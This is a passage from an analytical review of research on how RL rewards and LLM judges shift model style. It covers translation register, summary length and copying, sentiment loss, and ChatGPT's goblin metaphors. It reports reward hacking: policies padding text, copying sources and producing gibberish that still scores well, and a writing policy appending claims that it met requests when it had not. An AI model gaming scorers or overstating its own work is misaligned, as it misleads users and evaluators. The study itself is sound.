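Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, made a more direct comparison. They trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO on three different rewards: BLEU, COMET-Kiwi, and the sum of the two. Each policy reasoned in writing before it gave its translation. There was no KL penalty. These are the results for English to Chinese:

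| Reward used in training | BLEU | COMET-Kiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 |
| BLEU | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| COMET-Kiwi | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 |
| BLEU + COMET-Kiwi | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 |

The choice of reward changed BLEU by 17 points among policies trained from the same starting point. Feng and colleagues use sample translations to describe the resulting styles. The policy trained on BLEU translated literally and stayed close to the reference's phrasing, sometimes at the expense of nuance. The policy trained on COMET-Kiwi preserved the meaning with freer wording, and the one trained on the sum of the two rewards fell in between.

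The last row of the table helps separate style from quality. The policy trained on both rewards achieved about two thirds of the xCOMET gain that COMET-Kiwi alone produced, and its BLEU rose by 10 points instead of falling by 8. Most of the improvement in meaning was therefore possible without abandoning the wording of the references. COMET-Kiwi alone didn't reward the policy for keeping that wording. The remaining third of the gain might be real quality, or it might reflect preferences that xCOMET and COMET-Kiwi share because they belong to the same family of metrics.

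Literal and free translation are styles rather than registers, since a free translation can be colloquial or solemn. Feng and colleagues' comparison shows that the reward shapes the wording, but not whether it shifted the register, because they didn't count formal, literary or archaic words.

Feng and colleagues also noticed that the policy changed the language it reasoned in, although the reward covered only the format of the answer and the quality of the translation. At the start the policy reasoned in English. By step 1,600 it was reasoning in the language it was translating into, even for language pairs absent from its training. This may be trait hitchhiking, if reasoning in the target language tended to come before better translations, but they didn't test that explanation.

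### Rewarding a richer vocabulary

Literary translation needs a wide vocabulary, and ordinary fine-tuning can narrow a model's. *Diversity-Aware Literary Machine Translation with Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör, 2026) measured this effect on books translated between English and Turkish or German. Its main measure, MTLD, is the average length of a stretch of text before its words become too repetitive, so a higher value means a more varied vocabulary. For Turkish to English, Qwen3-14B started at 149. Fine-tuning it to imitate human translations lowered this to 96. Reinforcement learning on BLEU, COMET and a length penalty then raised it to 133, although that reward had no term for variety.

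They went on to reward variety directly. In the more successful version, each translation earned more the less it overlapped with the other translations sampled for the same sentence:

$$R_{\text{variety}}(y_i) = 1 - \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{BLEU}(y_i, y_j),$$

where $G$ is the size of the group. This term made up a fifth of the total weight. In a control run they kept everything else the same but replaced the term with a constant zero. For German to English, the variety reward raised MTLD from 114 to 127 and lowered BLEU from 28.5 to 27.6. COMET, COMET-Kiwi and BLEURT changed by about 0.001.

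This is the best-controlled evidence in translation that a modest stylistic term in the reward changes a policy's style. Learned metrics may show little of this change, and a developer who tracked only COMET would have concluded that the two policies were equivalent.

In early runs, the policies also exploited this reward by padding their translations, since a longer text has room for more distinct word pairs. Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör added the length penalty for this reason. When they tripled the weight of the variety term for English to Turkish, BLEU dropped from 9.0 to 3.3. Raising the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ from 0 to 0.2 reduced variety, cutting MTLD from 1,086 to 606. COMET also declined, though far less steeply.

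The Turkish figures may be unreliable. MTLD was 133 when the variety term had a weight of 0.1, 1,086 at 0.2 and 182 at 0.3, though the other weights also changed slightly. A gradual effect would not produce this pattern. Each figure comes from a single run, and MTLD may be unstable for Turkish because one word can take many endings. There was no human evaluation, so it is unknown whether readers would find the more varied translations more literary. Technical manuals can also have a wide vocabulary, so variety alone doesn't show that a translation has a literary register.

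### A policy that turned to classical Chinese

The closest real counterpart to the running example is DeepTrans, which Wang and colleagues made by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 600 steps, or two passes through the data. Their judge, DeepSeek-V3, graded Chinese translations of English literary sentences from 0 to 100.

By step 300, the translations had taken on a distinctly classical style, like ancient poetry, with words uncommon in modern Chinese. The source sentences were from English literature in general and did not warrant this style. Evaluators based on GPT-4o rated this policy higher than the initial one, while COMET-Kiwi rated it much lower. By step 600, the classical style had disappeared, the COMET-Kiwi score was back to about its initial level, and the GPT-4o scores had risen further.

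If a developer had stopped after the first pass, the policy would have had better grades from two language models and a classical style that nobody had requested. The only automatic warning came from COMET-Kiwi, which is known to be unreliable on literary texts, so the developer could easily have dismissed it.

Wang and colleagues consider the classical style a fault because they wanted translations that Chinese readers can understand easily, and the style suits only some genres. In their account, DeepSeek-V3 gave classical translations high grades, so the policy converged on them as a local optimum, a solution that scores better than similar ones but isn't the best possible. Later in training, the policy produced translations that scored even higher.

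Wang and colleagues repeated the training with two coarser grading scales. With five grades, the classical style appeared and then disappeared, as before. With three grades, it was present at step 300 and stronger at step 600, and COMET-Kiwi scores stayed low. They conclude that a wide scale lets the reward reflect small improvements, which the policy can follow out of the local optimum.

Suppose the judge would give a mediocre modern translation 60, a good modern one 72 and one in classical Chinese 80. On the full scale, the good modern translation outscores the mediocre one whenever both are in the same group, so modern translations keep improving and may eventually overtake the classical ones. On a scale of three grades, both modern translations might get a 2 and the classical one a 3. The reward then no longer favours the good modern translation over the mediocre one, and only favours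 writing in classical Chinese.

This qualifies the earlier point that a coarse verdict would often leave a plain and an archaic translation tied. A coarse scale hides small differences of every kind, including a small stylistic preference on the judge's part. But if the preference is large enough to change the grade, the scale hides the improvements that would have competed with it.

The KL penalty probably didn't cause the recovery. Its coefficient was only 0.001, and Wang and colleagues describe no change to it in the run with three grades, where the style persisted.

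### How strong the evidence on register is

The evidence for a biased judge in DeepTrans consists of sample translations from stories by O. Henry and the dip in COMET-Kiwi. Wang and colleagues published no counts of classical words, so the share of translations affected is unknown. They also didn't report having DeepSeek-V3 score pairs of translations that differ only in register, which would have tested directly whether the judge scores classical Chinese higher.

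Without that test, other explanations remain possible. Classical translations may have scored well because they were more accurate, as in the O. Henry example. The policy would then have picked up the style only because it accompanied accuracy, and the style would have faded once the policy could translate accurately into modern Chinese, which also matches what happened.

The starting policy may have contributed too. Before reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on 4,000 DeepSeek-R1 translations of non-literary text, and DeepSeek-R1 comes from the same developer as the judge. If DeepSeek-R1 sometimes uses classical phrases, this step could have made them common enough in Qwen's output for reinforcement learning to amplify. The comparison of grading scales is informative, but the evidence is limited. It appears to rest on one run per scale, so chance could explain why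 the run with three grades didn't recover in time.

Five evaluators fluent in both languages compared DeepTrans with three other models and rated it best for fluency, accuracy and literary quality. But they saw only the final version, after the classical style had disappeared. No readers rated the policy at step 300, when the GPT-4o evaluators and COMET-Kiwi gave it conflicting scores. Such ratings might have resolved some of the conflict.

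Neither kind of automatic score is a good substitute for such readers. One of the GPT-4o evaluators used the same grading prompt as the training reward, so it may have missed the same problems with register. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that automatically computed metrics barely correlated with any of the 11 qualities that people rated in short stories. LLM judges favoured machine writing like their own, and their scores did not track the most subjective human ratings. The study warns of a feedback loop in which models penalise human expression and favour predictable prose. It examined original fiction, whereas a translation judge has a source text to check against, so the results may not fully apply to translation.

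None of these translation studies isolates archaic wording. Doing so would require two scorers that rate accuracy the same way and differ only in how much they reward archaic language. Researchers would train the same starting policy against each scorer several times, count archaic words at regular intervals, and have translators judge whether each source called for them. The control run by Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör is the closest to this design, but it tested variety of vocabulary. DeepTrans is closer in subject but had no control. "Did he await" therefore remains a constructed example. The studies make each step of it plausible, but they don't measure how large a bonus real scorers give to archaic English or how far training would spread it.

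## Summarisation

Unlike the translation studies, summarisation research has directly measured how much a reward model favours one stylistic trait, length. A summary should be faithful to its source and cover the main points, but a scorer that rewards these qualities can also reward others. Rewarding coverage favours long summaries, or dense ones that drop small words to fit more in. Rewarding faithfulness favours copied sentences, which are nearly always true, and very short summaries, which contain little that could be wrong. Emotional tone can change too, because a summary can report every fact but leave out the writer's anger.

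### Cut-off endings and copied sentences

ROUGE, the standard automatic score for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written one, but does not measure grammar. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model to raise ROUGE on news articles and had people rate 100 of its summaries from 1 to 10. The model trained on ROUGE alone scored highest on two versions of the metric but wrote the least readable summaries, which often ended in short, truncated sentences. A model that also learned to imitate human summaries was rated best for both readability and relevance. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left the ROUGE-only model's scores out of its comparison because the summaries read so badly.

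Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, replaced ROUGE with a reward model. They trained it on 60,000 human judgments, each picking the best of four summaries, and used it to train GPT-2. The policy became what they call a "smart copier", with 71% of its sentences copied from the source when summarising Reddit posts and 98% when summarising news.

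Their raters preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summary for 97% of the posts and 89% of the articles. The second comparison involved no reward model or training, so the preference for copied text, or for something that accompanies it, came from the raters.

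Copied summaries tend to be accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries per model from each of two datasets and found that 26 and 29 of the copying policy's were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only to imitate human summaries. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, so raters may have favoured copied summaries only because they were more accurate. Alternatively, hurried raters may have looked for copied sentences as a quick check of accuracy, and so rewarded copying itself. Distinguishing these explanations would require scoring copied sentences against equally accurate paraphrases.

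The amount of copying also depended on the starting policy. When reinforcement learning began from the model trained to imitate human summaries, the policy copied only 6% of its sentences when summarising Reddit posts and 30% when summarising news articles.

### A measured preference for length

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, took more care with the raters, training them, answering their questions in a shared chat room and giving them regular feedback. On a subset of comparisons, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The policies started from models trained to imitate human summaries of Reddit posts.

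Copying no longer dominated. The larger policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, shared 46% of its word pairs with the source, slightly less than the 49% shared by the model it started from. This might be because the raters were better supervised or because the starting point was different.

OpenAI's post *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that raters tended to prefer longer summaries and that the policies converged on the longest length allowed, 48 tokens.

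Stiennon and colleagues then tested whether the reward model shared this preference. They asked raters to improve existing summaries with small edits, and had other people and the reward model compare each edited version with the original. These are the results for the larger reward model:

| Effect of the edit on length | Reward model preferred the edit | People preferred the edit |
|---|---|---|
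| Shorter | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| Longer | 89.2% | 88.6% |

The paper's main text gives a slightly lower figure, 62.6%, for the reward model on shortening edits. People also chose lengthening edits more often than shortening ones, perhaps because adding a missing fact improves a summary more than trimming a phrase does. But while the reward model agreed with people about lengthening edits, it chose shortening edits less often than they did, by at least ten percentage points. The pairs aren't strictly minimal, since the edits changed content as well as length, but they are still good evidence that the reward model had a bias beyond its raters' preferences.

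To find out how much of the policy's success was due to length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons. In simplified notation, it is

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = q_A - q_B + \lambda \log \frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B},$$

where $q$ is a number fitted for each policy, $\ell$ is the length of its summary, and $\lambda$ measures how much length helps. Setting the last term to zero predicts how often people would prefer each policy if the lengths were equal. This lowered the larger policy's win rate against human-written summaries from 70% to 65%. In log-odds, that is a drop from 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounts for about a quarter of the policy's lead.

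The correction requires the lengths to overlap, which is one reason the researchers had kept only human summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. It also can't distinguish a preference for length from a preference for the information that extra words carry. Coverage improved the most in training, so the regression probably removes some real improvement in quality. The remaining gains look solid. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) openly reproduced the improvement, including its growth with model size, using Pythia models.

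### Past the point of improvement

Stiennon and colleagues also ran an experiment with human raters that Gao and colleagues later simulated with a gold reward model. They trained a range of policies against an earlier reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, using KL penalties of different strengths. The raters compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With further optimisation, people liked them less even as their predicted scores kept rising, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices. According to OpenAI, the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human-written ones. The decline therefore began roughly where few human-written summaries had a higher predicted reward.

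The strangest summaries came from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point, compared with 14 and 18 for the two final policies. A 28-year-old Reddit user had asked whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. The policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and later demands a change to this "policy pls". Other summaries describe an employee, a landlord and a roommate as "stubbornly" doing something, and most end with a plea for help, often spelled "pls halp". This is reward hacking by the earlier criteria, since the user asking about gymnastics wasn't stubbornly postponing anything.

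At least one element of the style matches a reward model preference that Stiennon and colleagues measured. They added "What should I do?" to human-written summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and aren't asking for advice. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the question higher 66% of the time. About two thirds of the posts in the dataset concern relationships, where a closing request for advice often belongs, so the reward model may have learned to favour such endings in general.

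The larger reward model made this mistake only about 26% of the time, but it did worse on another test. When choosing between a post's title and the same title repeated twice, it preferred the single title only 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the smaller model. None of these tests explains "stubbornly" or the misspellings. Such text may have been so unlike the training data that its score was close to arbitrary.

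### Reward models that share an error

If a preference like this arises by chance in one reward model, averaging several should reduce it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?*. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then turned each into a reward model five times with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per task and size.

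The 25 reward models performed almost identically on held-out comparisons. For Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds were each used to select the best of 16 summaries, their selections differed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

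The researchers combined the scores of five reward models using the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalises summaries that the models score differently. Only score differences matter in the Bradley–Terry model, so each reward model can have its own baseline, which would make a median meaningless. The researchers therefore added a small training penalty that keeps the scores centred on zero. The ensembles worked better than single reward models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked best.

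Reward model ensembles still didn't prevent drift in length. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, while policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too verbose. Averaging reward models fails here because it reduces their independent errors but not a bias they share. If five models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, averaging reduces it to about 0.022, but a stylistic bonus of 0.02 that they all share stays at 0.02. Subtracting the standard deviation of the models' scores from their average doesn't help either, because they all give the bonus.

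Summary length drifted in opposite directions under the same training method, which suggests that the scorers set the direction. Training for quality probably made summaries longer because the reward models learned from the data of Stiennon and colleagues, who had measured a preference for length. Training for factual consistency probably made them shorter for the same reason that Pang and colleagues' experiment produced two-token summaries.

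Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less, with members that share one underlying network and differ only in small added parts. They also share whatever that network learned in pretraining, so they seem less likely than separately pretrained models to expose a common bias.

### Summaries that lose their emotion

A drift in tone is harder to trace to a scorer. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 and Mistral models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles with clearly positive or negative sentiment. They compared proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

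Their main measure is sentiment variance. A fixed classifier gives each summary a sentiment score, and the variance of those scores across the dataset falls if the summaries all become neutral. They also compared the distribution of sentiment in the sources, $P$, with that in the summaries, $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

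This is zero when the distributions match. It rose from 0.082 for a model that only imitated human summaries to 0.145 after PPO with $\beta = 0.1$. Sentiment variance fell in every run:

| Training | $\beta$ | Sentiment variance | Change from imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | – | 0.210 | – |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| PPO | 0.1 | 0.121 | −42% |
| PPO | 0.2 | 0.073 | −65% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
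| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |

Three people who judged 50 pairs found the PPO summaries more neutral, with an average rating of 2.1 against 3.4 for imitation. Low variance alone could not rule out that the summaries had all become equally gloomy. ROUGE rose slightly, so someone tracking only ROUGE would not have noticed the change.

To find the cause, Krasitskii and colleagues split the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, into three parts:

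$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \beta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{clip}}.$$

The last part comes from the clipping rule. The researchers moved in 50 small steps from the weights before reinforcement learning to the weights after it, and added up how much each part raised or lowered the probability of emotional words. They conclude that the KL penalty caused about 82% of the suppression.

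Their figures don't support attributing 82% of the suppression to the KL penalty. The 82% is the share of the KL penalty's own effect that is negative, and the corresponding shares are 58% for the reward and 75% for the clipping rule. If all three parts had the same total weight, the KL penalty would account for only 38% of the suppression. *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (2026), an earlier paper by the same team, attributes 62% of the suppression to the KL penalty and 28% to the reward. In that paper, the reward's average effect on emotional words was positive and slightly larger than on neutral words, the opposite of what a scorer that favours neutral prose should produce.

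The explanation also fits poorly with theory. In the exact solution given earlier, a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, here the imitation-trained model, so the variance should rise back towards 0.210. In the experiments it fell further. Krasitskii and colleagues argue that the penalty suppresses rare words, and emotional words are often rare. But the penalty is smallest when the policy uses each word as often as the reference policy does, so it gives no reason to use emotional words less often than the reference policy. The pattern might come from training that stopped far from the optimum or from an error in the implementation.

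Relaxing the penalty on emotional words did restore some feeling, which fits their account better. Variance rose from 0.121 to 0.158 or 0.167, depending on how far they relaxed it. They say this reduced the drift by 18% or 22%, although by the variance figures it recovered 42% or 52% of the loss.

The claim that the effect is stronger in languages with complex word endings is even weaker. After training, variance was higher in Hungarian (0.175) and Finnish (0.163) than in English (0.121), so the summaries were less neutral by the paper's own measure. The earlier paper does report larger losses for Hungarian and Finnish, but relative to the source texts, so those losses include the sentiment any model loses when it shortens a text. Its non-English data was also machine-translated, which the team acknowledges may have altered the sentiment.

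These summaries did become more neutral, and the imitation-trained baseline makes it unlikely that shortening alone was responsible. The reward model may score neutral wording higher, but the shift could also come from a change in length or content that affects the sentiment classifier, or from a tendency the models already had. *SENTINEL*, a study of how sentiment changes as language models process a text repeatedly, found that negative texts were especially prone to becoming neutral, without further training. Krasitskii and colleagues could test the reward model directly by replacing a phrase such as "deeply concerning" with a neutral one of the same length and comparing the two scores, much as Stiennon and colleagues did with edited summaries.

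## Chat assistants and creative writing

Unlike translations and summaries, most chat replies and short stories have no source text to check their tone against, so a stylistic habit can spread through many conversations before anyone decides it is a fault. The best-documented example in a deployed chatbot is the spread of goblin metaphors in ChatGPT, which OpenAI traced to one of its training rewards.

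### The goblin reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff were checking its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

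The 175% rise in goblin mentions didn't look especially alarming at the time, and no test score or training metric showed the problem. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate, but if one reply in 10,000 had mentioned a goblin, the rise would have made it one in about 3,600.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions told the model to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

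The instructions could account for part of this, since a model told to be playful will probably use more whimsical metaphors. But mentions of goblins also seemed to become more common with each release, so OpenAI suspected the training. Researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

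Comparing outputs for the same task matters because playful tasks could both attract goblins and earn high scores, which would produce a link across tasks even if the reward were neutral. Within tasks, a neutral reward should favour the goblin outputs in about half the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but a figure of 76.2% requires at least 21, with the reward favouring the creatures in 16. A neutral reward would favour them in 16 or more of 21 datasets only about 1% of the time. The result is somewhat more likely to be due to chance than that figure suggests, because the researchers singled out this reward after looking at others.

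The audit doesn't show that the word itself raised the score. Outputs containing "goblin" may have been more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to measure playfulness. In that case, training would have reinforced the word because it appeared alongside jokes that scored well. OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly given particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures. Replacing "goblin" with "bug" in the same outputs and scoring them again would test directly whether the word mattered, but the company published neither such a test nor the size of the score difference.

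### Beyond the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, yet a third of the mentions of goblins came from conversations without them. The researchers therefore tracked how often the creature words appeared during training, with and without those instructions. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

The update rule from *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* suggests why the proportions might match. Dividing both sides by the answer's current probability gives its relative growth:

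$$\frac{\Delta \pi(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)} \approx \eta \sum_{x',\,y'} \pi(y'|x')\, K(y, y')\, A(y').$$

The right side of the equation no longer includes the answer's starting probability. So if reinforcing goblin mentions in Nerdy replies affects ordinary replies as strongly as other Nerdy replies, the mentions become more common by the same factor in both, however rare they were in ordinary replies at first. On this reading, the network learned to mention goblins more often but hardly learned to limit them to the Nerdy personality.

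Mentions of creatures could also have grown in both settings without any transfer between them, if another reward in the same training favoured creatures. A training run without the Nerdy reward could have ruled this out, but OpenAI doesn't report one. It says the evidence taken together suggests transfer, which is reasonable because the Nerdy reward stood out clearly in the audit.

The habit could also pass from one model to the next. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the Nerdy reward makes a model mention goblins more often, more of these examples contain goblins, and a model trained on them becomes more likely to mention goblins too. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were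 legitimate.

This feedback loop weakens the KL penalty. In the exact solution, one round of training multiplies a style's odds by $e^{b/\beta}$. If the next model starts by imitating the first one's outputs, its reference policy already has the higher odds, and another round multiplies them again. At a factor of three per round, a metaphor that appears in one reply in 10,000 would appear in about one in 42 after five rounds.

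OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The drop would be expected even if the model itself hadn't changed, because the Nerdy prompt had produced two thirds of the goblin mentions. In training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing creature words.

GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause of the goblin mentions. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed this while testing it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt against mentioning them. The increase is consistent with the feedback loop, but the Nerdy reward may still have been in use when GPT-5.5's training began, so the increase can't be attributed to the loop alone.

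### What OpenAI's account leaves open

OpenAI doesn't explain why creatures appeared. It also doesn't say whether the Nerdy scores came from a reward model or an LLM judge, or what the scorer had learned or been told to look for. In the personality's instructions, OpenAI describes the world as strange and asks the model to enjoy that strangeness. A judge given a similar description might treat a goblin as a sign of that strangeness and score the response higher, but this is a guess.

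It is also unclear why goblins spread more than, say, dragons. The model may have written "goblin" slightly more often than "dragon" before reinforcement learning, which then amplified the difference. The raccoons and pigeons suggest that the reward favoured whimsical images more broadly. If so, removing a list of words from the data would leave other whimsical images in it.

It is also unclear when the habit began. OpenAI says it may have started before GPT-5.1, and doesn't say when the Nerdy reward entered training. The account is therefore good evidence that the reward amplified the goblin references, but much weaker evidence of what first caused them.

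### Em dashes

Em dashes are among the most widely discussed habits of chatbots, but the evidence that a reward caused them is weak. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words and Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, while two of Meta's Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2, ranging from 0.3 to 17.1.

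These differences suggest that training after pretraining has a large effect, since developers probably pretrain their models on similar web text. The rate can also change quickly within one company, as OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 used only 1.4. Freeburg also cites a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had adjusted the rate in response to users' preferences.

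The only direct comparison does not support the idea that preference training adds em dashes. The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote four in 8,186 words and the version tuned to follow instructions wrote none in 9,241, though four dashes are too few to establish much.

Freeburg proposes that models learn to mark boundaries with dashes from Markdown, a plain-text formatting system common on developer websites, and that later training amplifies or suppresses the habit. Freeburg acknowledges that this theory is hard to test because it fits either outcome. A rival explanation is that the habit comes from digitised nineteenth-century books, which used many em dashes. Later training also includes imitation of example answers, which could determine how often models use em dashes without any reward. Scoring the same sentences with em dashes and with commas would show whether a particular reward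 model favours em dashes, but Freeburg didn't test any reward models.

### Judges that favour literary nonsense

Researchers have directly measured AI judges' preferences in literary prose, but the role of those preferences in training is unconfirmed. According to the AFP report *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, published in The Star, Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich tested OpenAI's GPT models as judges. He began with a few flat sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding elements such as references to the body, film noir atmosphere or technical jargon. The models rated the literary quality of each version out of 10, and Heilig repeated the tests many times.

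The most extreme versions meant almost nothing. The models gave a high rating to one that described an "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". They consistently scored nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features switched on, and the preference persisted from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. AFP gives no scores, so its report doesn't show how large the preference was.

These tests are mainly evidence that the judges don't reliably penalise a lack of meaning. They don't isolate the effect of literary register, because the extreme versions changed the content, grammar and imagery along with the vocabulary. *What is Good?* (2026) took literary passages and weakened one feature at a time, such as vocabulary, rhythm, voice or sentence structure. The two models in the study were much more sensitive to structure and voice than to vocabulary alone.

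Both results can be true. A judge that responds to voice might rate Heilig's fragments highly because they resemble experimental fiction, yet barely change its score if someone replaced a few words in a well-constructed paragraph. For the running example, this suggests that the inverted word order of "did he await" could matter more than the old-fashioned verb. *What is Good?* also found that the models' stated reasons didn't always match the scores they gave, so developers can't rely on a judge's explanations to determine which matters more.

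Human readers may have similar weaknesses. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who wasn't involved in Heilig's research, told AFP that it wasn't clear people are very different. The article describes no human ratings of the same phrases, so the tests show a preference but not how far it differs from human taste.

Some commentators go further and infer that OpenAI trained GPT-5's prose against judges like these. Chatbot prose does resemble the test phrases. Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* quotes machine-written fiction in which laughter pools on the floorboards like liquid amber. It also reports that different models reuse the same images, describing everything as an echo, a whisper or a void. Pooling, whispering and a void all appear in Heilig's most extreme example.

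This resemblance is weak evidence about training. A model that both writes and judges uses the same weights for both, so its writing and its scores could favour the same images even if no judge had provided rewards during training. OpenAI has not confirmed the inference. To test it, researchers would have to train the same model with and without such a judge and count these images in the fiction each version writes.

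### Automatic scores for creativity

LLM judges can also overrate coherent machine-written stories. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, people rated human and machine stories on 11 qualities. Their ratings differed significantly only on authenticity and elaboration, both in favour of the machine stories. The LLM judge's scores differed significantly on all 11. For some qualities, the judge gave every machine-written story the same score, regardless of which model wrote it. In GRPO, a preference for machine-written stories affects training only when some stories in a group sound more machine-like than others, because a bonus shared by the whole group cancels out.

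In *AI is Misled by GenAI*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban estimated how much of machine writing's high originality scores comes from wording. They gave seven language models and 30 people a version of the Alternative Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. They scored the answers with four automatic tools, two trained to rate originality and two that measure distance in meaning. They also scored less wordy versions of the machine answers that kept the core ideas.

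The original machine answers outscored the human ones by a median of 1.46 standard deviations. Rewording reduced the gap to 0.80, so nearly half of it depended on style. If the scores followed normal distributions, a random machine answer would outscore a random human one about 85% of the time before rewording and 71% after.

The rewording may have removed some original details along with the wordiness, which would exaggerate the effect of style. Even so, a policy trained against these tools could raise its scores by using more words to express the same ideas. The machine answers were also less varied than the human ones. Rewording reduced that gap only from 0.85 to 0.57, so the models' ideas were probably more alike than the humans' ideas.

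### A writer trained into gibberish

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train the base version of Qwen3-32B, which had only been pretrained, on mainly Chinese writing prompts. The rewards came from a conventional reward model fitted to about 200,000 comparisons. The responses soon became largely unreadable gibberish. The trained model still scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public benchmark covering 100 kinds of writing, above Qwen's own instruction-tuned version (8.64) and DeepSeek-R1 (8.55).

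For comparison, Jia and colleagues trained a second policy from the same starting point using a judge that compares two responses. The judge writes criteria suited to the prompt, then a critique, then a score for each response. For each prompt, the algorithm picks one of the policy's responses at random as a reference. A response that beats the reference earns a reward of 1, and any other response earns −1. The algorithm skips prompts for which nearly all the rewards are the same, because an unusual reference may have distorted the comparison.

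The researchers also evaluated the policies with a separate reward model, which they had fitted to human preferences on their own test set:

| Reward used in training | WritingBench | Separate reward model | Average response length | Average length of self-justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 6.89 | 1.23 | – | – |
| Conventional reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 | 1,872 | 417 |
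| Judge comparing pairs | 8.29 | 3.84 | 1,292 | 58 |

The last column measures a habit that many chatbot users will recognise. After the requested text, the policy added an explanation of how well it had met the request, even when it had not. These explanations made up 22% of the average response from the first policy and less than 5% from the second. They account for about 60% of the difference in length between the two policies' responses.

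A scorer's accuracy on held-out comparisons was again a poor guide to how well it worked in training. On a test set of cultural and creative writing, the conventional reward model agreed with people's choices 64.7% of the time and the judge only 57.5%, but the language model trained with the judge wrote better.

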